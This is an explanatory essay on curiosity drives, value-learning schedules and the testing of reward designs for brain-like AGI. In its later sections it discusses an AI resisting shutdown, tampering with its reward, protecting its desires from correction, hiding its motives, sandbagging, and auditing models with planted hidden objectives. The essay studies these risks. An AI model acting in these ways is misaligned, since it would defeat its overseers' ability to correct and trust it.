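Pathak and colleagues trained a network to guess from two successive images which action the agent took between them. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with that guess, so training didn't push the network to represent them. The curiosity reward was the error in predicting this network's summary of the next image.

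A curious agent and an ordinary one each searched a 3D maze of nine rooms, earning a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When they started 270 steps from the vest, the ordinary agent scored 0% and the curious one 100%. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of runs, and the ordinary one never succeeded. The curious agent still solved the 270-step version when static covered 40% of its view. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent rewarded only for curiosity learned to cross more than 30% of the first level.

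In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments. The agents beat random play in 75% of the Atari games. With more parallel training, one discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

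The researchers suggest that curious agents do well in games because designers arrange games to lead a player from one new thing to the next. The real world isn't arranged this way, so the game scores probably overstate how often curiosity would lead to something useful. Even in the games, the curious agents sometimes did worse than random play, as in *Ice Hockey*.

A curiosity reward that ignores noise the agent cannot affect, such as leaves in the wind, still fails if the agent can influence the noise. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes reached the goal consistently. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes such an agent as having the "remote control".

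In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) passed each image through a network with fixed random weights and rewarded the agent for its error in predicting the output. The same image always gives the same output, so the agent can learn to predict it, and the error can fall as the agent sees more images like it. They compared this method with others on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

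| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for errors in predicting the next image | 400 |
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Rewarded for errors in predicting the random network | 8,152 |

The agent that scored 400 got stuck on the game's equivalent of the television. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms couldn't predict which one it would be in next, and it kept moving back and forth between them. Even the best agent rarely learned to save its keys for the last two doors, because using them earlier gave an immediate reward.

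### What recent agents count as new

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the noisy television an open problem and returns to rewarding improvement in the model. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) suggests rewarding the change in prediction error from one moment to the next. If the error is 0.2 elsewhere and 1.0 at the television, the agent gets 0.8 for turning to the television, 0 for watching it, and −0.8 for turning away, for a total of 0.

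Researchers who want curious language models have to decide what counts as new. Some methods reward a model for producing text that is surprising by its own standards, but *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise that score by writing incoherently, which is specification gaming by the earlier test. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) instead penalises an agent for observations that add nothing to what it knows. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses curiosity only to trigger a lookup. When a phone agent is unsure how an unfamiliar app works, it looks the app up and writes itself a reference card, and its curiosity ends when it has what it needs.

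*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that today's language model agents aren't curious, because their model of the world stays the same while they try varied things. The paper would call an agent curious only if it predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it goes, chooses actions for what they will teach it, and keeps what it learns. For example, an agent studying a new material would hold several hypotheses, run the experiment that best distinguishes them, and use the result to choose the next one. In the most open-ended form, it would also choose its own questions.

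A brain-like AGI would meet most of these conditions by design, because its world-model never stops learning. Its reward function would determine whether it chose actions in order to learn from them.

### What a curious system would want

Curiosity is a thought-based reward because it depends on what the world-model already contains, so a fact that rewards a beginner gives an expert no reward. But this reward targets something that people value only as a means. People want discoveries because they find them useful or interesting, while the system would want to make discoveries whether or not anyone benefited.

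Byrnes writes in *The technical alignment problem* that curiosity makes safety worse, because a system curious enough about patterns in the digits of π might wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. If the system were rewarded for prediction error, digits it couldn't predict would keep rewarding it, as static on a television would. Rewarding learning progress instead removes that problem but not the wider danger. Each subject offers a limited amount of progress, so the system has to keep finding new ones, and it might need more and more equipment to study them.

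Nate Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that keeping people around is not the most efficient way to satisfy curiosity. He is responding to some people's hope that a curious AI would keep humans around because they are interesting. An AI's interest in people could also be bad for them. Byrnes doesn't want an AI that weighs his welfare against its curiosity about how people behave when they are on fire.

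A curious planner would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would learn nothing more. The game experiments show a very simple version of this. Pathak's Mario agent got no reward for surviving, yet it learned to kill or dodge enemies. The researchers suggest this was because an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game. Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so death only sent the agent back to the start. The agents still avoided dying because they had seen the start many times and could predict what happened there.

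Curiosity could also lead a system to wirehead. Turner's argument that trained agents don't generally pursue reward relies partly on their never trying every possible action. A curious system might edit its own reward signal just to see what would happen, and one success could make it want to do so again.

### Five ways to limit it

The simplest way to limit curiosity is to give it much less weight than the other rewards. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 0.01 and the game's own reward by 1, and scores improved in four of five games with sparse rewards. But even a small curiosity reward can outweigh the task reward over many steps. If a task takes 1,000 steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end, while curiosity gives 0.5 per step before weighting, curiosity contributes 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, five times as much as the task. *Modularized Reinforcement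 Learning on LLMs* notes that the balance needs careful tuning and that fixed settings may not suit other tasks or later stages of training.

A weak drive can also control behavior when the stronger ones yield no more reward. Once the best agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect these dangers still seemed new to the agent because it had rarely survived long enough to get used to them.

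Reducing curiosity gradually as the system becomes more competent would avoid a sudden change, but the system can still lose its skills if nothing else rewards them. Pathak's Mario agent, trained on the first level, covered an average distance of about 319 on the third level without further training. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to about 98. The agent had reached a point it couldn't get past, received almost no curiosity reward, and slowly got worse. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. A designer would also need a test of competence to decide how fast to reduce curiosity, and a system that enjoyed exploring would have a reason to fail it.

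Byrnes prefers to switch curiosity off before installing the intended motive. Setting the curiosity reward to zero isn't enough, because the value function would still assign a high value to investigating until the system had investigated many times without reward. He would therefore also reset the value function, as in *Reward button alignment*, though this erases the learned value of useful habits too.

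Developers would have to switch curiosity off late enough that the system can learn without it, and early enough that the system can't resist. Byrnes worries that they may have to find the right moment by trial and error, on systems that might be trying to deceive them and escape, and he has no good answer to this. Switching curiosity off would also conflict with his favourite plan, in which honesty grows out of a delight in understanding. An adviser built that way might need to keep some of the drive permanently.

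A designer could instead restrict what the system is curious about. Byrnes thinks some restriction may be necessary anyway, because a system with undirected curiosity might spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds, or in a simple mathematical rule that it runs in its head. The human brainstem seems to direct newborns' attention towards faces and speech, and a programmer could do the same with simple detectors. But a system directed towards people might want to experiment on them. Pathak's method has a similar drawback, since it directs curiosity towards whatever responds to the agent's actions, and people respond to almost everything it does.

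The last option is a mild aversion to dangerous knowledge. One of Byrnes's readers has suggested studying "incuriosity" drives in toy models, and a designer could build one with a detector that estimates the probability that a subject is dangerous. Suppose that learning how to make a poison gives a progress reward of 0.4, and the detector puts the probability of danger at 90%. If the code subtracts half of that probability, the total is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, so the system would study something else. For a subject rated at 5%, the total is 0.375.

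Because the aversion is mild, a system trying to treat a poisoned patient could still look up the poison, but so could a system with a strong motive to hurt someone. A stronger aversion would stop both. It might also teach the system to look away from dangers it ought to report, much as people look away from a suffering friend. It would also hinder a system meant to advise on dangerous AI, which would have to study the subject.

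### Would the system stop learning without it?

Byrnes argues that switching off a system's curiosity drive need not ruin its abilities, and should eventually improve them, because a knowledgeable system explores whenever exploring serves its goals. As an example, he has made himself read extremely boring books because they would help him do something he wanted to do.

For example, suppose a system is trying to build a better solar cell and has two designs, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, but can't tell which is which. Choosing at random is worth 5 on average. A test would identify the good design but reduce the payoff by 1, so testing is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the system would run the test even without a curiosity drive. If the test reduced the payoff by 6, testing would be worth only 4 and the system would guess instead, though a system with a curiosity drive might still run the test.

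The system can do this calculation only if it knows that both designs exist and what the test would reveal. A beginner knows neither, which is why Byrnes thinks curiosity is essential early in training.

One reader doubted that the claim holds even for an expert, because situations change. An AI trying to save someone from a fire might not notice a hose because it had no urge to look around. Byrnes answered that a chess program doesn't need a special drive to protect its queen, because it learns that losing the queen usually loses the game. If failing to look around were an obvious mistake, a clever enough system would notice and correct it. This works for mistakes with visible consequences, but a system may never find out about a discovery it missed.

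Another commenter, replying to Soares, went further, arguing that machines may not need a curiosity drive at any stage. A kitten has to play because it can't inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network. Many copies could also pool their experience, each acting on a different guess about the world until it succeeded or failed. But the first brain-like AGI would have no trained network to copy, and letting copies act on their guesses until they fail would be a reckless way to train something dangerous. A third commenter accepted that a superintelligence could behave curiously as a result of planning, but asked how a system would become superintelligent without the drive.

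The experiments offer a little support for Byrnes. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in one maze, then trained it to find the vest in another. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent that had pursued both rewards in the second maze from the start. This suggests that skills gained through curiosity remain useful under a different reward, but the agent did not plan with a world-model, and a maze experiment is limited evidence about general intelligence.

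If Amayuelas and colleagues are right that language models don't explore out of curiosity, then these models proved difficult theorems without it. But they started with an enormous amount of human knowledge, much of which curious people had discovered. Amayuelas and colleagues also say that developers have concentrated on getting models to answer given questions rather than think of good ones. A system that lost its curiosity might therefore still solve the problems people gave it but become worse at finding new ones.

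## When to switch reward and value learning on and off

A brain-like system learns facts in its world-model and desires in its value function, and a designer can schedule the two kinds of learning separately. Choosing when to switch off curiosity is part of that scheduling.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, argues that the world-model must keep learning for as long as the system runs, or the system would get nothing important done. He thinks a designer has more freedom with the value function, and could stop its learning after a while or pause it in certain situations.

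### A schedule and its risks

The steps that earlier sections described fit into a schedule with three stages.

| Stage | What learns | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| **The system watches recordings and predicts what comes next** | The world-model, with no reward | It forms the wrong concepts, or learns too little without curiosity |
| **The designer installs motives** | The value function and any detectors | Too early, and the concept doesn't exist yet; too late, and the system resists |
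| **The system works in the real world** | The world-model always; the value function always, sometimes or never | Endless updates teach it to exploit the reward; stopping them leaves it with outdated desires |

In the first stage every value is zero, so the system has no desires and no reason to resist anything. This makes it the safest stage, if prediction alone teaches the system enough. If the system also needs a curiosity drive, it will already want something by the time it understands people.

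The second stage has to happen after the system understands a concept and before it can resist changes to its motives. If the system understands honesty after 1,000 hours of training and can hide its motives after 1,500, the designer has 500 hours to install a motive, check it and start again if it went wrong. The designer can find the start of this period by testing whether the system understands honesty. The end is much harder to find, because a system that can hide its motives can also hide that ability.

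A second attempt has less time in the gap than the first, because resetting the value function erases the system's desires but not what the world-model has learned. A designer could avoid this by saving a copy of the system at hour 1,000 and starting every attempt from that copy.

### Sensitive periods in animals

Evolution also shaped when animals learn. Biologists call a stage of development when experience has an unusually strong effect a sensitive period, or a critical period if the effect is permanent.

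The best-known example is filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother. Goslings imprint on a conspicuous object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and motherless goslings have imprinted on boots and boxes. Byrnes sketches a mechanism in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An innate circuit in the bird's brain recognises mother-like objects very crudely, and during those hours it trains a second, learned detector on whatever the bird is looking at. The learned detector never changes after that, but it keeps contributing to a reward for staying close to the object. Byrnes considers this plausible but says he hasn't read the literature deeply.

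If he is right, a crude label is good enough when the timing is right, because the large moving thing a gosling sees in its first day is almost always its mother. A designer could likewise make up for a crude label by controlling what the system sees while a detector is learning.

Researchers partly understand what opens and closes the imprinting period in domestic chicks, which lasts roughly their first three days. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, imprinting can't start until the chick's senses, motivation and movement are ready. The thyroid hormone T3 also has to reach the brain. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* reports that T3 in the brain peaks just before hatching and rises again during imprinting, and that chicks don't imprint if researchers block its inflow. The period closes less permanently than Byrnes's sketch suggests. *Suppressive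 Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that chicks aged four to six days usually can't imprint, but can about 30 minutes after an injection of T3.

The length of the period also depends on experience. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* describes the period as self-terminating, and it can last a few days longer if no suitable object appears. A designer could copy this by freezing a detector once it has had enough good examples, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

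A harsher example comes from the 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that when they reopened the eye, the kittens were very clumsy, and most neurons in the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes images, responded only to the other eye. The same procedure had far less effect on an adult cat. According to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, kittens' vulnerability to eye closure starts suddenly around the fourth week of life, stays strong from the sixth to the eighth, and is gone after the third month.

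*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that after at least a month with one eye closed, over 98% of the recorded neurons no longer responded to that eye. When the researchers closed both eyes from birth, more than half of the neurons still responded to both. Disuse alone therefore doesn't explain the damage, and Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the closed eye had lost a competition with the open one.

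Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) argue in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods* that only the closing defines a critical period, and that inhibition helps make earlier changes permanent. They reject the standard account, in which this critical period opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature. The evidence for that account is that drugs that strengthen inhibition make the period start early. But the cortex already learns from retinal activity before the eyes open, so on that account learning would have to stop when the eyes open and resume about a week later. They also point out that animals with artificially strengthened inhibition don't develop normal vision.

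They think permanence is useful because later areas of the cortex build on the primary sensory areas, and a fixed foundation keeps perception consistent for life. But the effects of poor input during the period are permanent too. A designer who freezes a detector would face the same tradeoff. The kittens are only a loose guide, though, because their visual cortex corresponds to part of the world-model, not the value function.

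### Sensitive periods in artificial networks

Artificial neural networks can have sensitive periods that nobody designed. Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto showed this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019). To imitate cataracts, they trained an image classifier on blurred pictures, then switched to clear ones. If the switch came after the first 40 to 60 passes through the data, the network never fully recovered. Its error rate was about 6% with clear pictures throughout, and over 18% when the blur lasted for 140 passes. Starting with upside-down pictures instead did no such lasting harm.

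A network that learns well at first can also lose the ability to learn later. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a linear model achieves. They largely prevented this decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. In 2025, Vivek Farias and Adam Jozefiak proposed a more selective method that resets a unit only when it has practically stopped firing.

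If a value function loses plasticity, the AI's desires will freeze at a time the designer didn't choose, even though learning is still switched on. Resetting little-used units is a remedy, but it could erase units that are rarely active only because the situations they respond to are rare. For example, a unit that responds to plans that would injure people might hardly ever fire. A designer would have to exempt such units from resets, which requires knowing where they are.

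### Too much updating and too little

Byrnes argues that if the value function never stops learning, it will fit the reward function more and more closely, including the reward function's mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may eventually find that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families. He calls this over-sculpting and compares the learning process to a river that "wants to flow into the sea". A designer can block one route to a flaw in the reward function, but learning keeps pushing the system towards other routes.

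Stopping the updates, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting, removes this pressure but leaves the system with desires built from concepts that may stop making sense as it learns more. Its desires also depend on accidents, such as the order of its early experiences or the random numbers that started its training. When updates continue, a designer can at least read the reward code and ask which strategies it would rate highly, but with a frozen system the designer has nothing similar to read. Byrnes considers this second problem minor compared with the first.

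He thinks people underestimate the danger of stopping because their own concept of human flourishing seems to extend safely to any case. When they ask whether a strange new way of life would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good, a judgment that relies on their innate drives. A system that had only learned which things people call flourishing would lack those drives, and could make mistakes that people would find blatant.

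A commenter was less worried, because today's language models already reason fairly well about unusual moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing. The commenter also thought that much of morality comes from culture and argument. For most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day, and some people now feel a very broad compassion because thinking about the arguments for long enough changed their feelings. If so, freezing a system's values early could rule out such moral progress. Byrnes replied that people absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to, so cultural learning also depends on reward.

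Researchers mostly agree that a powerful system perfectly fitted to a flawed reward would be catastrophic. They disagree much more about a system whose desires stopped changing. Some expect it to wipe out humanity, while others expect philosophical errors, or a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

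Another commenter noted that the two terms suggest a happy medium, even though a system can have both problems at once. It might have learned to exploit one flaw in its reward while still holding an outdated idea of something else.

### Why one stop for everything is too crude

In ordinary machine learning, engineers often stop training early because a network tends to learn the main pattern in its data before it learns the random noise. In 2020 John Wentworth suggested that something similar might help an AI learn human values, if what people want is simpler than the details of how they collected the training data.

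Byrnes doubts that the intended desire, to avoid misleading people, is simpler than the desire to avoid being caught at it, since both require keeping track of what other people believe. He also expects a system to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. In the earlier example of an inspected worker, freezing the weights at the start would keep the values of "task done" and "seen as done" at 0.5 each. Freezing them after 22 missed fakes would keep "task done" below 0.05 and "seen as done" above 0.95. Neither choice would produce a system that cares only about finishing the task.

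Stopping all of this learning would also prevent the system from forming useful habits. Byrnes thinks this might reduce its abilities somewhat, though planning could do much of what habits would do. He suggests letting other desires keep changing as long as they stay weak. But several weak desires can together outweigh a strong one, as recharging and list-keeping did earlier, so the designer would also have to limit their combined strength.

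### A detector that learns only when people are present

Byrnes illustrates a more selective method with a mechanism he thinks exists in the human brain. The brainstem has crude innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch. When one of them fires, it trains a learned detector to respond to whatever the person is thinking at that moment. The learned detector can then respond to the thought of a friend alone.

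*Neuroscience of human social instincts* adds that the brain controls when the learned detector learns. When something sets off the innate detector, a reflex first draws attention to it, much as a punch draws a person's attention before the brain assigns blame. While the person is imagining or remembering something, the learned detector still produces an output, but its learning rate is zero.

Without this pause, the learned detector would gradually stop responding to thoughts of an absent friend, as it would with the spider that is out of sight. Each thought of the friend would be labeled 0 because no innate detector had fired. At a learning rate of 0.2, ten such thoughts would reduce an output of 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.06.

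Byrnes thinks the brain uses the same method to read other people's feelings. One of its detectors learns which thoughts go with pleasure, but only while the person is attending to their own body. When they turn to someone else, learning stops, and the detector's output serves as a guess about how the other person feels. If learning continued, the detector would learn to associate signs of pain with comfort whenever a comfortable person watched a friend in pain.

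### What the pause explains about Omega

Byrnes used the person-detector to explain his answer to Omega, an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he destroys a planet of happy aliens. The aliens have no faces, communicate by gurgling, and live too far away for any signal from them to reach him, so none of his innate detectors would respond to them. But his learned detector responds to his belief that they are suffering, which makes the thought of destroying their planet unpleasant. Because that detector learns only when people are present, getting away with earlier, smaller harms doesn't train the reaction out of him.

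One reader doubted that people are so reliable, and guessed that at least 1% to 5% would keep pressing Omega's button. The reader thought that most people behave well because they depend on others and because the police catch offenders fairly often. Byrnes agreed. He uses the case to show that such a motive is possible, without claiming how common it is.

In July 2026 he wrote in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that he had wrongly come to connect paused updates with kindness in general. What matters is that his reward function responds to his beliefs about the aliens. Paused updates by themselves produce phobias and risk aversion.

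Gating protects whatever the detector has learned, including its mistakes. In a 2021 essay, Scott Alexander described fears that experience fails to correct, which he called trapped priors. If the mere idea of a spider causes alarm, the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are alarming, and the brain gets no signal that garden spiders are harmless. Thousands of harmless encounters may change nothing, and the person may need carefully planned exposure therapy. In the same way, a gated detector that had learned to ignore some people's suffering would go on ignoring it.

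### Switching reward off for an episode

A designer might also want to switch reward off for a while, for example when nobody can check the system's work. Setting the reward to zero while the value function keeps learning would be a mistake. Suppose the system values careful work at 1, and for one night the code returns 0 because the supervisors have gone home. Ignoring later rewards:

error = 0 − 1 = −1

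At a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to 0.9 after one night and to about 0.48 after seven. The system has learned that careful work is worth less, although the designer meant to give no opinion. To give no opinion, the designer also has to set the learning rate to zero for the night.

The same switch could limit the damage from tampering. In the earlier example, a system that wrote a reward of 100 into its own signal came to value doing so at 10 after a single success. If the untampered reward never exceeds 1, the code could skip value learning whenever the signal is larger, and the value function would not change. But a system that wrote a reward of 1 would pass this check, and after enough repetitions it would value tampering as much as a real press of the button. In either case, the world-model would still learn that tampering is possible.

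Pausing creates another problem if the system can detect the pauses. No reward corrects its behavior during a pause, so if it finds a harmful shortcut on an unsupervised night, its value function will rate the shortcut just as highly next time.

### A system that does its own gating

The system may disrupt a designer's schedule by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants, as people refuse an addictive drug they have never tried. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term exploration hacking for something similar. Byrnes finds that name too negative, since the behaviour is good for the programmer if the system is protecting desires the programmer likes, and bad if it is avoiding correction.

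An AGI would have more direct ways to control its own learning. It could set its learning rate to zero, build a successor with different update code, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo it. People can do very little of this because brain surgery is much harder than editing a program.

Byrnes expects most AGIs to want this protection, since a system with a goal about the future has a reason to keep that goal. His example is a man partway through a long project to prevent nuclear war, who would refuse a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him content with the world as it is.

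Byrnes calls this a very strong default, not a certainty. People often welcome changes in their values and say they are older and wiser, though he allows that they may be making the best of something they can't prevent. A commenter answered that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and that a far more capable AGI would. Neither has evidence from a system that could edit itself.

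If the default holds, the system may keep the desires it has when it gains this ability. It could switch off learning in its value function even if the designer planned for that learning to continue, so the second stage of the schedule matters whatever the designer decides about the third.

### Two dilemmas

By July 2026 Byrnes had reduced the problem to two dilemmas. One, the visceral reaction updating dilemma, is whether the system should keep learning from the signals that indicate what is good or honest. If it keeps learning, new technology will eventually create situations in which the signals no longer match what the designer intended. If it stops, its ideas will change until what it learned earlier no longer means the same thing.

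The value drift dilemma is whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If the designer doesn't, nobody can predict what the system will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in prevents the system from growing morally, and the fixed values may break under the same changes.

Byrnes finds every option intuitively unacceptable. He used to reject one plan because of one side of a dilemma, reject the alternative because of the other side, and conclude that no solution exists. He now thinks this was a mistake, because both dilemmas would apply to the future of human society even if AGI were impossible.

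He leans towards continuing to update values rather than locking them in, as human society already does. His favourite plan, the truth-seeking adviser, would postpone some of the trouble, since the adviser would already be working on the problem before the most disruptive technologies arrived. He also expects the system to use foresight to preserve the values it cares about. That would help only if those values were good when it began protecting them. While updates continue, a flaw in the reward can still distort them.

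One reader of the 2025 essay hoped that an "alignment curriculum", in which people teach the AI as they would a child before it becomes superintelligent, could do more to align it. Byrnes agreed that a designer has to plan the reward function and the training environment together. But he thinks no environment, including a loving upbringing, can make up for a bad enough reward function.

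## Testing a reward design before relying on it

A designer who has chosen a reward function, a training environment and a schedule can test them before the system does any real work. It makes sense to start with tests that need little time and compute, since they can rule out a bad design before anyone trains a powerful system.

### Reading the code as a cheat would

The cheapest test is to read the reward code and ask which situation would give the highest number. The health assistant described earlier fails it, because forced exercise would score very well. A made-up formula for such an assistant has other loopholes:

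reward = steps / 10,000 + hours slept / 8 − |resting pulse − 60| / 60

Good advice might get the user to 10,000 steps, eight hours of sleep and a pulse of 66, for a reward of 1 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.9. If the assistant had the user's phone strapped to a machine that shook it 200,000 times, the first term alone would be 20. If the designer caps each of the first two terms at 1, faking all three readings gives 2. The cap cuts the gain from cheating from about 19 to 0.1, but cheating still gives more reward than good advice and is probably easier. To remove the gain, the designer would have to change what the code reads.

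In the comments on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes separates whether a system plans ahead from whether it treats the reward calculation as something it could alter. Any combination can go wrong. A planner might work out how to overwrite its reward signal and wait for a good moment, while a system with no foresight might tamper a little by accident, get rewarded, and tamper more each time. So a designer has to look for loopholes that a clever planner would spot, and also for small accidental gains that could lead a simple learner to tamper.

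Even a careful reader of the reward code will miss goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun, where the code was correct. A reader also can't check a reward term that comes from a trained detector, because no one can tell from the detector's weights which inputs would fool it.

### Toy agents

To find out what a reward teaches, a designer has to train an agent with it. The aintelope project, which began in 2022, set out to test Byrnes's ideas on small simulated agents with built-in drives. Two of its researchers, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö, published eight simple grid worlds in 2024. In some, an agent needs food and drink but can have too much of either. In others, agents share a resource that they can use up. The worlds are meant to show whether an agent keeps maximizing something it needs only a limited amount of, or pursues one goal and neglects the rest.

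One of Byrnes's readers proposed a toy test for thought-based rewards. The designer gives an agent information that it isn't supposed to use, much as a coding system sometimes sees the tests for its own work. The designer then compares reward functions by how soon, if ever, the agents start using the information.

A toy model can also be purely mathematical. *Physics of RL*, whose simulations linked varied training to reward-seeking, models each attempt at a task as one of two kinds. The system either reasons about what the grader rewards or just does the task. Each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the more successful kind becomes more common.

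A simplified version shows why variety matters. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 starts out as reward-seeking, and that reward-seeking succeeds 60% of the time while direct work succeeds 50% of the time. Let the odds of reward-seeking grow by the ratio of those rates, 1.2, in each round of training. If direct work catches up after 20 rounds and the growth stops, the odds have reached

1.2²⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 0.04

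or about 1 to 26. Now suppose the system trains on ten kinds of task at once, and each passes on a tenth of its effect on the reward-seeking habit to each of the others. The habit then grows 1.9 times as fast on the logarithmic scale, and after the same 20 rounds the odds are 1.2³⁸ / 1,000, or about even. (Skill at direct work doesn't transfer in this example.) In the simulations, the rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task it needs to win.

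The mathematical model unrealistically assumes that getting better at direct work does nothing for reward-seeking and that the effects of different tasks simply add up. One commenter wanted it to account for the effort of thinking about the grader, which is wasted if the system needs the ordinary skill anyway. The model's author suggests testing it on language models in which researchers set the size of the advantage and the starting frequency of the habit.

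If the result holds, it weakens the evidence from toy agents in general. A designer usually trains a toy agent on one task, the setting where reward-seeking is least likely to take over. The agent may also be too simple to fail in the way the designer fears. An agent with no concept of what its supervisor believes can't learn to deceive the supervisor, so its honesty is little evidence about a system that has the concept.

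### A world whose inhabitants don't know it is simulated

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes testing brain-like agents as intelligent as people by raising them in a closed simulation, or simbox, such as a society with medieval technology. Developers would not tell the agents that their world was simulated. They could watch how agents with different designs treated one another over many simulated lives, then build on the designs that produced kind agents. An agent that has never heard of a computer is unlikely to think of hacking its way out. The method suits a learner that starts without knowledge and wouldn't work for a language model trained on the internet.

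Such a world would allow tests that nobody could run outside it. For example, the developers could let a villager find a spell that makes everyone obey the caster. If 300 villagers found it and none used it, the developers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such villagers would use it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

But the simulation is safe only because the villagers lack the knowledge that matters most. They don't know that they are programs, that they could copy themselves, or that a few lines of code determine what they enjoy. They also have no technology that could separate the things that normally go together in a concept such as human flourishing. Developers could include stand-ins, such as a drug that feels wonderful in place of direct access to the reward signal, but a villager who refuses the drug has still never had to decide what to do about the reward signal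 itself.

To do useful work, an agent would eventually have to learn modern science, including how it was itself built. Its value function might keep learning too, so the agent that developers relied on would differ from the one they had tested. Simbox tests could be very useful for rejecting designs whose agents turned cruel in the village, but they would give much weaker support to designs whose agents stayed kind.

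Cannell's test also raises a moral problem. If brain-like agents are conscious, as Byrnes expects, the developers would be deceiving them all their lives and sometimes making them suffer to see how they react.

### Reading the value function

An engineer could have a brain-like system consider a thought and then read the score that its value function gives. Consider the inspected worker described earlier, after many fakes that nobody caught:

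| Thought | Score |
|---|---|
| The task is finished, but the supervisor thinks it isn't | About 0.05 |
| The task isn't finished, but the supervisor thinks it is | About 0.95 |

The worker's record could be spotless, and these two scores would still reveal what it wants.

To interpret the scores a system gives its thoughts, the engineer has to find the system's concepts first, and also has to think to ask the right question. A low score for a single thought can mislead. "Copy myself onto the internet" might score near zero because the system has never considered why it would want to, yet score very highly as part of a plan that ends with the supervisor being satisfied forever. So the engineer has to read the scores of whole plans, including plans the system hasn't made yet. Detectors can help with this if training hasn't made them unreliable.

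### Audits with a planted secret

Researchers can test their inspection methods by training a model to have a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams then tried to identify the model's objective. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

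Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned this into a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned the behaviour from invented documents about themselves and others from sample conversations. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

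The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A steering pattern meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9% |
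| Many continuations of raw text, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |

The average results hide large differences between models. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped a little on the easiest models, but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could turn up good evidence without helping, because the investigator used it too little, couldn't separate the signal from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

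Allowing ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones is generous, because an engineer auditing a real system would have up to ten suspicions and no answer key. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a stricter contest. A red team of three or four people prepared models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on a test, and a blue team had to identify them. To win outright, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every sandbagger and no more than 50% for any honest model. A referee also had to rate its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for clarity. The blue team could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart.

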